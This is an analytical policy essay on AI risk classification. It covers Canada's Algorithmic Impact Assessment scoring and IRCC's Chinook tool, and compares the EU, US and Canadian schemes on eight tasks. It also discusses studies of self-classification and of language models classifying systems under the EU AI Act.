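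For companion chatbots, the best answer is probably a specific law like California's, backed by lawsuits. Lawsuits would help voters much less. If someone misses a deadline because of a chatbot, no court can restore their vote, they would struggle to prove how it happened, and they have little money at stake. Election authorities could instead ask the main chatbots the same few hundred questions every week in the weeks before a vote and publish each product's errors. Developers could then correct a wrong deadline while people still had time to register.

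## Canada's scored questionnaire

A list covers only the uses its writers thought of, which is partly why companion chatbots were missed. Canada's federal government scores systems instead. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department that wants to automate all or part of a decision about someone must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Each answer earns points, and the total puts the system at one of four levels.

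### From answers to a level

The current version has 65 questions about risk, divided into six areas, and 41 about mitigation, according to the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page (updated May 2026) of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets administrative rules for federal departments. The examples below come from the secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025).

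| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Does the service attract intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation? |
| System | 9 | 17 | Is there a manual alternative if the system goes down? |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Will the process be difficult to explain? |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | Does it concern benefits, permits, immigration or something else? |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Can the effects of the decision be reversed? |
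| Data | 16 | 55 | Does the system use personal information? |

The points for these areas add up to the raw impact score, which can't exceed 169. The mitigation answers are worth up to 77 points, for things like consulting the people affected, keeping an audit trail and giving people a way to challenge a decision. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points (62 of 77) has its raw score reduced by 15%, and one that earns fewer gets no reduction. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level.

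These were the main duties at each level in the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The secretariat has since amended the directive, but its requirements for peer review and human involvement still get stricter at higher levels.

| Level | Score | Peer review | Public notice | Final decision | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little to no impact | 0–25% | None | None | The system may decide alone | None |
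| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | Required | The system may decide alone | None |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one expert | Required | A person must decide | Head of the department |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | Required | A person must decide | Treasury Board |

From Level II, people who are refused something must also receive a plain-language explanation that covers the system's role in the decision.

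### One assessment, added up

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) uses two tools on work permit applications from people already in the country. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) covers both. The tools sort applications by complexity and automatically approve the eligibility of routine ones. An officer then checks whether the applicant is admissible and makes the final decision. The tools can't refuse anyone or recommend a refusal. IRCC staff wrote all the rules without machine learning, but the directive also covers rule-based systems like these.

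IRCC used an earlier version of the questionnaire, with a maximum of 126 points.

| Area | Points | Maximum | Answers that earned the most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 9 | 27 | Very high stakes (4); public scrutiny or litigation (3) |
| System | 0 | 0 | |
| Algorithm | 0 | 6 | |
| Decision | 1 | 7 | Immigration services (1) |
| Impact | 20 | 42 | Makes judgements (4); one part of IRCC built it for another (4) |
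| Data | 22 | 44 | Personal information (4); several sources (4); links to other IT systems (4) |
| Total | 52 | 126 | |

The tools scored 52 out of 126, or 41%, which puts them at Level II. IRCC earned 35 of the 46 mitigation points then available, or 76%, and just missed the deduction, which would have taken 15% off the tools' score. That would have lowered it to 35%, still Level II.

The questionnaire's weights are odd. A system earned as many points for linking to other IT systems as for involving very high stakes, and the questions about data added more to the total than the questions about impact on people.

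IRCC's answers are odd too. It said that the stakes of the decisions were very high, then chose "little to no impact" for people's rights, dignity, health and finances. It reasoned that the tools only sort and approve files. But those questions were about the impact of the decision, and a decision on a work permit can determine whether someone can keep earning a living in Canada.

Even if IRCC had chosen "very high impact" for all four of those answers, its score would not clearly have reached Level III. Each answer it gave earned one point, and the maximum for the impact area implies that "very high impact" earned four. The change would have raised the score from 52 to 64, or 50.8%, which falls in the gap between the top of Level II and the bottom of Level III.

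A single answer changes the impact level only when the score is near a boundary. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a tool used on employment insurance files gives a raw score of 30, or 24%, which is Level I. One more answer worth four points would have put the tool at Level II, which requires a peer review and a public notice.

The mitigation threshold can have a larger effect. Suppose a department designs a visa-sorting tool under the current rules and gives it a raw score of 88, or 52%. That is Level III, so a person must make every final decision. The department has 61 mitigation points. Suppose that before launch it adds a way for staff to send in feedback, and that this is worth one point. With 62 points, the department gets its 15% deduction, which lowers the score to 74.8, or 44%. The tool is then at Level II, where it is allowed to make final decisions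 without a person.

### Who answers, and what nobody knows

The department that wants the system fills in the questionnaire, so this is still self-classification. The World Privacy Forum, a research group, notes in *AI Governance on the Ground* that similar tools from Dubai and Ghana also rely on self-assessment.

Officials who don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This rewards a department for not finding out, much as Gasiola and colleagues feared that firms would benefit from not looking for harms. Giving unknown answers the highest score instead would give officials a reason to investigate.

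Departments must post their completed assessments online, which is a safeguard because anyone can add up the points and see where the answers conflict. Outsiders can't do that with a US agency's one-line reason for a low rating. But much of the questionnaire is multiple choice. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Tamura and colleagues (2026) studied IRCC's assessment of its tool for sorting visitor-visa applications from abroad and found that only nine of the 65 risk questions asked for a long written answer.

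That tool is also at Level II, and IRCC again chose "little to no impact" on rights. The researchers compared the assessment with Reddit posts by applicants. One had watched the official processing time grow from about 210 days to more than 390. Another was pregnant, wanted her parents with her for the birth and worried that a second refusal would hurt their chances later. The posts show how waiting affects people, but not whether the tool made anyone wait longer.

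Automatic approval can make some people wait longer if a department doesn't assign enough officers to the files that the software doesn't approve. The Canadian Bar Association reports that Canada's Auditor General, in an audit of permanent residence applications, recommended that IRCC review the differences in processing time caused by its automation tools and put more resources into complex cases. IRCC's argument that a tool that only approves people can't harm anyone is therefore too simple. The 2025 questionnaire includes a question on whether people could suffer from *not* being subject to the tool.

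### How many systems have a score

Federal departments have published few assessments. IRCC's *Q-1772* (2023), an answer to a parliamentary question, lists seven IRCC assessments. In December 2023 IRCC said it had published more than the rest of the federal government combined, which implies a federal total of at most 13. Departments have added others since, including one in November 2025 for IRCC's tool for study permit extensions.

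By comparison, the government's first public AI register, released in November 2025, lists 409 systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found that 86% of them were for internal use. Many never needed an assessment because they have nothing to do with decisions about people. But "internal" is a poor guide to which systems needed one, since a tool that helps an officer judge a visa application is also internal.

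### The gate before the score

A department answers the questionnaire only if its system falls under the directive. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (June 2025) sets five conditions:

- a department covered by the directive uses the system, which leaves out the tax agency, among others
- the department developed, bought or significantly modified it after 1 April 2020
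- it plays a part in an administrative decision, meaning one that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests
- it replaces or assists human judgement
- it is in real use, including in a pilot that affects real people

The third and fourth conditions are broad enough to cover a system that summarises a client's information for an officer deciding on eligibility, which the EU's filter might exempt. They don't cover a chatbot that directs people to government websites, so scoring wouldn't have caught the wrong voting information described in the last section either.

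IRCC applies a narrower test. Its *Uses of technology across the department* explains that a tool needs no assessment if it doesn't make or recommend a decision about a client. IRCC therefore marks several sorting tools "not required", including one that assigns study permit applications to officers under rules that officers wrote. But the secretariat's guide covers systems that support a decision at any point and use rules people developed from experience and judgement. Those sorting tools probably need an assessment, unless they are too old to be covered or only apply rules written in law.

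### Chinook

The best-known test of the gate is Chinook, a tool that IRCC officers have used since 2018 to process temporary visa and permit applications in bulk. It displays information from the department's main case system in an Excel spreadsheet.

In *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024), IRCC argues that the directive does not cover Chinook because the tool contains no AI or decision-making algorithm, and officers still review what applicants submit and make the decisions. A sample study in December 2020 found that the tool made officers 18% to 30% more efficient, which IRCC attributes to less time lost to a slow computer system.

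In The Logic's *Internal IRCC tool to speed processing of immigration applications raises concerns*, some lawyers said they were seeing more form-letter refusals that seemed unrelated to their clients' cases. Bellissimo (2026), an immigration lawyer, argues that tools like this determine how information reaches an officer and what gets filtered, so it is no longer accurate to call them mere operational aids.

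One part of Chinook supports the critics. Officers can enter keywords and indicators that alert colleagues to a trend or concern, or flag an application for faster processing, for example because of a wedding. IRCC won't publish the keywords, because fraudsters could use them, and doesn't track overall how often they appear. Showing officers a warning beside the file about a type of applicant seems to be exactly what "assisting judgement" means. In September 2025 another department, Employment and Social Development Canada, published an *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* for a tool that summarises information for officers who handle employers' requests to hire foreign workers.

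A parliamentary committee recommended that IRCC assess Chinook, and IRCC agreed, expecting to finish in autumn 2023. IRCC's list of tools describes the assessment of a tool that is evidently Chinook as "in progress", and no finished version appears to be public. Yet IRCC says in *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*, a briefing note from February 2026, that it assesses every automated system that supports officers' decisions, whether or not the system uses AI.

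The work-permit assessment, which scored 52 points, allows a rough guess at the score Chinook would get. IRCC could dispute six of its answers for Chinook: that the tool makes judgements (4 points), does something no person did before (2), draws on several sources (4), analyses free text (2), has training data (1) and comes from a different part of the department (4). Without those points, Chinook would score 35 out of 126, or 28%, which is just inside Level II. At that level, IRCC would have had to get an expert review, tell applicants about the tool and explain its role in each refusal, which is roughly what the lawyers were asking for.

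### What the courts decided

*Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) reviews five Federal Court rulings on applicants' challenges to refusals that officers processed with Chinook. In *Haghshenas* (2023), the judge found that an officer had made the decision and that a decision's reasonableness doesn't depend on whether AI was involved. In *Raja*, the applicant lost because he had no evidence that Chinook had caused the officer to overlook anything.

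Three other applicants won because of flaws in the officers' reasons, not because of the software. In *Safarian* the notes were largely boilerplate and the reasoning was illogical. In *Khosravi* the officer had barely responded to a detailed study plan. The judge remarked that a tool that gives officers a truncated view of a file could lead to an unreasonable decision, but he didn't find that Chinook had done so in that case.

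*Mehrara* (2024) shows how hard that would be to prove. The applicants argued that the court record should have included the officer's working notes from Chinook, the risk indicators and the spreadsheet. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* explains that the judge decided he didn't need them because the mismatch between the evidence and the officer's reasons was enough to settle the case. He warned, however, that systematically deleting such material may not be best practice. An applicant who has to show that the tool changed the result therefore needs records that IRCC may already have deleted.

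None of these rulings depended on whether IRCC should have scored Chinook. The courts can correct a badly reasoned refusal if the applicant can afford to sue, but that doesn't make up for the missing review and notice.

### How close the score comes to the stakes

The questionnaire measures severity better than any list does because officials have to consider whether the effects of a decision are reversible, how long they could last, and whether the service deals with groups that already face discrimination. A list entry such as "visa applications" assigns the same risk level whether a refusal means a lost holiday or a lost livelihood.

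The questionnaire does worse on the other terms in the stakes formula. The 2025 version includes a question about the proportion of clients who will be subject to the system, not their number. A tool used on all 300 applicants for a rare permit falls in the top bracket, while one used on a fifth of two million visa applications, or 400,000 people, falls in the lowest. No question covers the error rate or the share of errors that officers catch, though a department that has tested its system would know the error rate and could estimate the share caught.

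Adding those questions would be simple, since the secretariat has already rewritten the questionnaire and changed its maximum scores. The decision about whether the directive covers a tool needs a different remedy. A department that excludes a tool could publish its reasons, as US agencies must when they take a presumed high-impact use out of that tier, and name the condition the tool fails. People could then have challenged IRCC's reason for leaving out Chinook from the start.

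## The same tasks under different lists, and what the labels predict

Canada scores tools that sort applications by rules officials wrote, such as IRCC's work permit tools. In the United States the same tools would not count as AI, because OMB excludes systems that follow only human-written rules. The EU Act would probably exclude them too. Schemes differ this much on many ordinary tasks, and the differences show which part of a use each scheme assesses.

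### Eight tasks under four schemes

The EU column below follows the European Commission's draft examples. The US federal column follows OMB's 2025 memo and ratings that agencies have published, and the state-court column follows the August 2025 guide from the AI Policy Consortium for Law and Courts. The last column applies Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making. "Inferred" marks answers that a scheme's definitions suggest but nobody has published. Unmarked cells come from a scheme's own guidance or a published rating.

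| Task | EU AI Act | US federal agencies | US state courts | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing a hearing | Not listed | Usually not high-impact (inferred) | Moderate | No score (inferred) |
| Searching case law | Listed but exempt | Not high-impact (inferred) | Moderate | No score (inferred) |
| Drafting a judgment | High-risk | High-impact if nobody really reviews the draft (inferred) | High | Scored, level unknown (inferred) |
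| Ranking job applicants | High-risk | Presumed high-impact, but typically not if an official can check and justify the result | Outside the guide (inferred) | Scored, level unknown (inferred) |
| Extracting addresses | Not listed, for court post | Presumed high-impact but determined not, for immigration enforcement | Minimal (inferred) | Scored if it assists a decision (inferred) |
| Sorting benefit claims | High-risk if it sets priorities or flags fraud | Presumed high-impact if it detects fraud | Outside the guide (inferred) | Level I or II, going by similar tools (inferred) |
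| Translating an interview | Listed but exempt | Presumed high-impact if live | Moderate (inferred) | Scored if it assists a decision (inferred) |
| Answering the public | Not listed | High-impact for one call-centre voice bot | Moderate to high | No score |

Fourteen of the 32 cells are inferred, and seven of those are Canadian, because a Canadian level depends on the answers given about a particular system, not on the task. OMB's memo and the Canadian directive don't cover courts, so for "drafting a judgment" those two columns refer to a department's own rulings, such as a decision on a veteran's claim.

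The schemes come closest to agreeing about drafting a judgment, though Brazil's court rules treat supporting text for a judge's decision as low-risk if the judge supervises. The schemes disagree more about transcribing, translating and extracting. Those words describe what the software does to a text but not how people use the result, so each scheme has to get that information from somewhere else.

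### Where the disagreements come from

Translation is one of the tasks the lists disagree on most. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management*, a page of examples from the draft guidelines, exempts translating the transcript of an asylum or visa interview as preparatory work. The Commission treats translating benefit applications in much the same way, reasoning that someone has to translate them but that the translation doesn't decide eligibility. OMB looks at the decision the translation is used for. An asylum claim can fail because two dates don't match, so a mistranslated date can lead to a refusal.

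The Commission adds that a system loses the exemption if it introduces "elements not contained in the applicant's statements". The Whisper studies found that speech recognition software sometimes does this by accident. An invented sentence leaves the applicant equally badly off whether or not it was a mistake, but classification depends on what the provider intends. A tool that invents a sentence by mistake therefore probably stays exempt, while one designed to fill gaps in a story does not.

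The schemes treat chatbots that answer the public differently because they protect different people, not because they disagree about how dangerous chatbots are. The EU entries cover software that helps an authority make decisions, so the Commission leaves out chatbots that tell migrants which form to use or guide visitors around a police website. Canada leaves out similar tools for a similar reason. The state-court consortium focuses on the person asking, who may not have a lawyer.

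The EU and the US differ on whether a human reviewer can change the risk tier of hiring software. A provider can work out the software's EU tier before selling it, but nobody can know its US tier until officials start using it.

Address extraction shows how little we can learn from a label about the consequences of an AI use. The Commission considers it administrative work when a court uses AI to look up where to post documents. DHS's ELITE also extracts addresses, and officers may then go to them. DHS and the Commission both look at the extraction step, which is clerical in either setting. Even posting a court document to the wrong address can be serious, because someone who never receives a summons may lose the case by default.

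Two uses outside the table show the same problem. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* examples leave out automatic number plate readers because they identify vehicles, not people, but OMB presumes that police tracking of private vehicles over time in public places is high-impact. At EU borders, software that flags a named traveller because the journey took unusually long is high-risk. Software that sends the car to an inspection lane for the same reason is not, even if guards then routinely check the passengers, who would struggle to tell the two cases apart.

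For health insurance, the European Commission's *Essential Services* puts software that prices a policy on the high-risk list, but not software that decides whether a claim is valid or how much to pay. The Commission accepts that claims handling may affect how much use a customer gets from the insurance, but leaves it out because Annex III mentions only risk assessment and pricing. For someone who needs an operation, a refused claim could easily cost more than a high premium.

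### One label inside one scheme

The same label can also get different results within a single scheme. The Commission's draft has at least six examples of speech-to-text software.

| What the software transcribes | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A court hearing, for the case file | Not listed | It doesn't analyse facts or law |
| A police interview, flagging changes in tone | Not listed, unless it amounts to emotion recognition | It draws no conclusion about truthfulness |
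| An asylum or visa interview | Listed but exempt | It prepares the file and gives no advice |
| A conversation about a benefit claim, with a summary | Listed but exempt | The case handler was present and can check the summary |
| An emergency call, picking out keywords | Not listed | It doesn't classify the call |
| An emergency call, using keywords to help judge how severe it is | High-risk | It helps to classify the call |

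The two emergency tools are hard to distinguish. Both pick out certain words from a call and show them to the call-taker, and a call-taker who sees "not breathing" will treat the call as urgent whether or not the software was meant to rate urgency. If the software in the fifth row misses those words, the caller may wait longer, and no high-risk duty requires the supplier to measure how often that happens.

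Only the benefits example depends on whether somebody can catch a mistake. The case handler heard the conversation and can compare it with the summary, which is a good reason for a lower rating. The asylum example has no such condition, so an official who wasn't at the interview and doesn't speak the applicant's language could decide the case from a translated transcript, and the software would still be exempt.

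OMB's reporting rules have a similar gap. Agencies may treat software that prioritises and categorises incoming emails as a common use and report it collectively. ICE's tip line also sorts incoming messages, but these come from people reporting crimes. ICE reported it separately, though an official who relied only on the description "sorting messages" would have had little reason to do so.

### How many systems are high-risk

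Estimates of how much AI belongs in the upper tier also vary widely between lists. While preparing its proposal for the Act, the Commission estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements (European Commission, 2025). The remaining 15% included systems that only need to carry a notice, so the high-risk share would have been below 15%.

In 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI, assessed 106 systems that companies were using or planning. It rated 18% high-risk and left 40% undecided, so the true share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The Act was still a draft, so these figures are out of date, but the size of the undecided group still matters because the reviewers were specialists with time to think.

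Agencies classed about 12% of US federal AI uses as high-impact in 2025, or 15% counting those they first presumed high-impact and then took out of the category. These figures aren't comparable with the Commission's estimate, though they are close to it. Agencies count each use they report, including research at NASA, while the Commission was guessing about a whole market before general chat assistants existed.

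### People classifying their own systems

In practice, it matters more whether the people who fill in the forms can handle ordinary cases than how lawyers resolve borderline ones. The main evidence on this is still the questionnaire study by Schnitzer and colleagues. The researchers turned the Act into a decision tree, which two legal experts checked. Users had to say whether the Act applied, whether the software was AI, whether its purpose was prohibited, whether it was high-risk and whether it needed a notice. Pop-ups offered definitions, worked examples, links to the law and an expert's contact details.

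The researchers watched 11 employees, who brought projects such as software that spots fights on trains from camera footage, robots that take apart car batteries and a tool that highlights problem clauses in contracts. The questionnaire recorded the clicks of the 67 who worked alone.

Besides confusing misuse with purpose, the 11 had trouble applying terms that seem clear. Many weren't sure whether their software was an "AI system". "Safety component" was harder, because the Act and the EU's machinery rules define it differently, and an engineer who knows the machinery definition can apply it without noticing the mistake. People whose product was unfinished or did many things struggled to state its purpose. When unsure, some may have just picked an answer.

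Ten of the 11 later rated the experience, and five agreed they had felt confident using the tool on their own. Among the 67, definitions and examples were the most popular help. Only six people opened the expert's contact details, yet participants rated the availability of an expert higher than anything else in the survey. The text of the Act helped least.

Schnitzer and colleagues recommended an official catalogue of classified examples, and the Commission's 2026 draft largely provides one. The draft's examples should help with cases close to them, but may help less with something like the emergency-call software, where a user could sincerely choose either row.

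The participants came from a single industrial firm, and few of their projects resembled the Annex III uses where the filter matters most. The study also did not score their accuracy. Schnitzer and colleagues cite an earlier study by Hanif and colleagues that tested whether people without legal training could classify accurately, but it used a draft of the Act. Nobody appears to have repeated that test on the final text with real systems and an independent legal classification of each.

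### Language models as classifiers

A company might ask a language model instead. In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026) had one model write 339 short descriptions of AI systems, each meant to fit one of four tiers. They then gave a smaller model the relevant articles of the Act and asked it to identify each system's tier.

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many of the systems in a tier the model found with how often it was right when it named that tier. The model scored 0.87 for prohibited systems, 0.85 for high-risk ones, 0.65 for "limited" risk and 0.45 for "minimal". It recognised only 29% of the minimal-risk systems, and about half of the systems it called "limited" belonged in other tiers, so many of its mistakes overstated the risk. It still missed 12% of the high-risk systems, or about ten of 86.

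The scores for the highest-risk tiers probably overstate how well the method would work in practice. The prompts asked for descriptions that clearly fitted their tier, whereas real systems come with muddled descriptions written by someone who wants a low rating. A few descriptions were still unclear, such as one of a system that manipulates social media to sway voters, which could be high-risk or banned. No legal expert has validated the labels. The low scores for the lower tiers may be partly due to how the researchers defined "limited" risk, which they based in part on the Act's article on data quality, although that article applies to high-risk systems. They also used a small model that is well behind the best ones now available.

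Better models answer questions about the Act accurately. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) tested five specialist assistants and three general systems on 110 open questions. The best four answered about 90% completely correctly, and only two of the specialists beat all the general systems overall.

The two questions that systems failed most often were both about the Annex III exemption. One asked whether software that structures or deduplicates information for a listed use is high-risk. The experts who wrote the test wanted a clear "no", but the systems tended to answer "not necessarily". Each of the eight systems answered twice, and a language model graded every answer three times. Of those 48 grades, 45 were fails. The other question, about software that detects patterns in past decisions, got 43 fails out of 48.

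But "not necessarily" is the better answer, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, and deduplication software that also ranks the documents loses its exemption. Virgolin and colleagues concede that these two failures may partly reflect the question-writer's preference for a decisive answer. On the benchmark's most-failed item, then, specialists and machines disagreed about the exemption, and the Act's wording is closer to the machines' answer.

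Neither test measures the harder part of the job, which is finding out how a system is used in practice. A model can state the exemption perfectly and still miss that officials at one benefits office have stopped opening the original reports, because its only information is a description written by the company that wants the low tier.

### What incident records can show

There seems to be no published count of how many cases of serious harm from AI involved a use in a high tier, which would be the obvious test of a list. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) codes 1,901 incidents by the type of harm and by which organisations supplied or used the system, then checks whether those companies had disclosed such risks to investors. It uses the EU Act's definitions of provider and deployer, but doesn't assign the incidents to risk tiers.

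*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) lists the three collections of AI incidents that researchers mostly use: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor and the AIAAIC repository. The AIAAIC has more than 2,200 incidents, all from media coverage, sorted by sector, technology, purpose and impact, according to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026). The AI Incident Database records details such as sector and type of harm. A researcher who wanted the legal tier would have to work it out for each case, usually from a news story that doesn't mention the intended purpose or whether the software profiled anyone. For the ICE recruits sent on the wrong course, the database lists the tool as unknown.

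The collections don't count the same things either. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that the AI Incident Database includes alleged harms and near misses, while the OECD separates incidents from hazards that could plausibly lead to incidents and uses language models to sort news reports. According to the paper, harm from AI is so underreported that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a lower bound for most kinds of harm.

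Reported incidents are also a biased sample. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that these databases hold only what somebody published or volunteered, and that developers have little incentive to share what they learn about their own failures. A chatbot insulting a customer is more likely to be reported than a care summary that leaves out a woman's delirium, because neither she nor her social worker knows about the omission.

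An invented example shows how far this can mislead. Suppose a country has 10,000 AI systems in a high tier and 90,000 in a low one, and a database holds 40 serious incidents from the high tier and 60 from the low one. The list looks bad because most incidents came from the low tier. But it looks good when we compare rates, which are 4 incidents per 1,000 systems in the high tier and about 0.7 in the low tier. Now suppose the database captures half of the high-tier incidents, because people are watching for them, but only one in 20 of the low-tier incidents. The real totals would then be 80 and 1,200, or 8 per 1,000 systems in the high tier and about 13 in the low tier, so the low tier is more dangerous.

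Nobody knows the real reporting rates, so we can't tell which of these countries resembles our own. The EU's rules may make the problem worse, because the Act will require reports of serious incidents for high-risk systems but not for exempt ones. The official records will then make high-risk systems look more dangerous, whether or not they are, and the Commission could take that as proof that the filter works.

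### Facts that say more than the label

Even without incident data, there is enough evidence to show what labels predict well. A label that names a judgement about a person, such as "ranking applicants", gives a fair idea of how badly an error could hurt that person, while one that names an operation on text or sound gives almost no idea. Error rates varied widely among speech-to-text systems tested on the same task, and among voting chatbots too, so no label is much help in predicting how often a product will be wrong.

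Three further facts would help: how many people the use affects, whether anyone can undo the harm, and who could notice a mistake. The state-court consortium already uses two of them in its definitions. It calls a use moderate-risk when errors are typically "discoverable and rectifiable" if a person checks diligently, and minimal-risk when a person can verify the output easily. Its examples don't always fit these definitions, since a transcript, for instance, is easy to check only while the recording exists.

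Suppose the same software gets 1% of addresses wrong in three offices. A charity posts 500,000 newsletters, and 5,000 people don't get theirs. A court posts 20,000 summonses and gets 200 addresses wrong. The post office returns half of those summonses, but the other 100 people don't know that someone is suing them. An enforcement agency plans 2,000 home visits and gets 20 addresses wrong. Its officers catch 15 of the errors before they leave, and the other five households open the door to officers looking for someone else.

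The three facts show that the court and the agency both need more scrutiny than the charity, even though the newsletter is the worst of the three by numbers alone. The label "address extraction" doesn't show this. The facts don't settle whether the court or the agency needs more. A person who missed a summons can often ask the court to reopen the case, while nobody can undo a raid on the wrong home. But the court's errors affect 100 people and the agency's five, and some of the 100 will find out about the judgment only when money leaves their bank account.

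This argument is based on how the stakes formula works, and nobody appears to have tested it. Canada's questionnaire covers reversibility, but no published study seems to have checked whether systems with higher scores produce more complaints, successful appeals or corrected decisions. Departments already hold some of those records.

A government could test this more directly by drawing 200 random outputs from each of 20 systems in different tiers. Auditors would compare every output with its source and grade any error by how much it could hurt the person concerned. At ten minutes each, the 4,000 outputs would take about 670 hours, or roughly four months' work for one person. The auditors could then see whether the tier, the label or the three added facts best predicted the potential harm they found. Offices that delete their recordings or working notes would have to keep them during the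 test.
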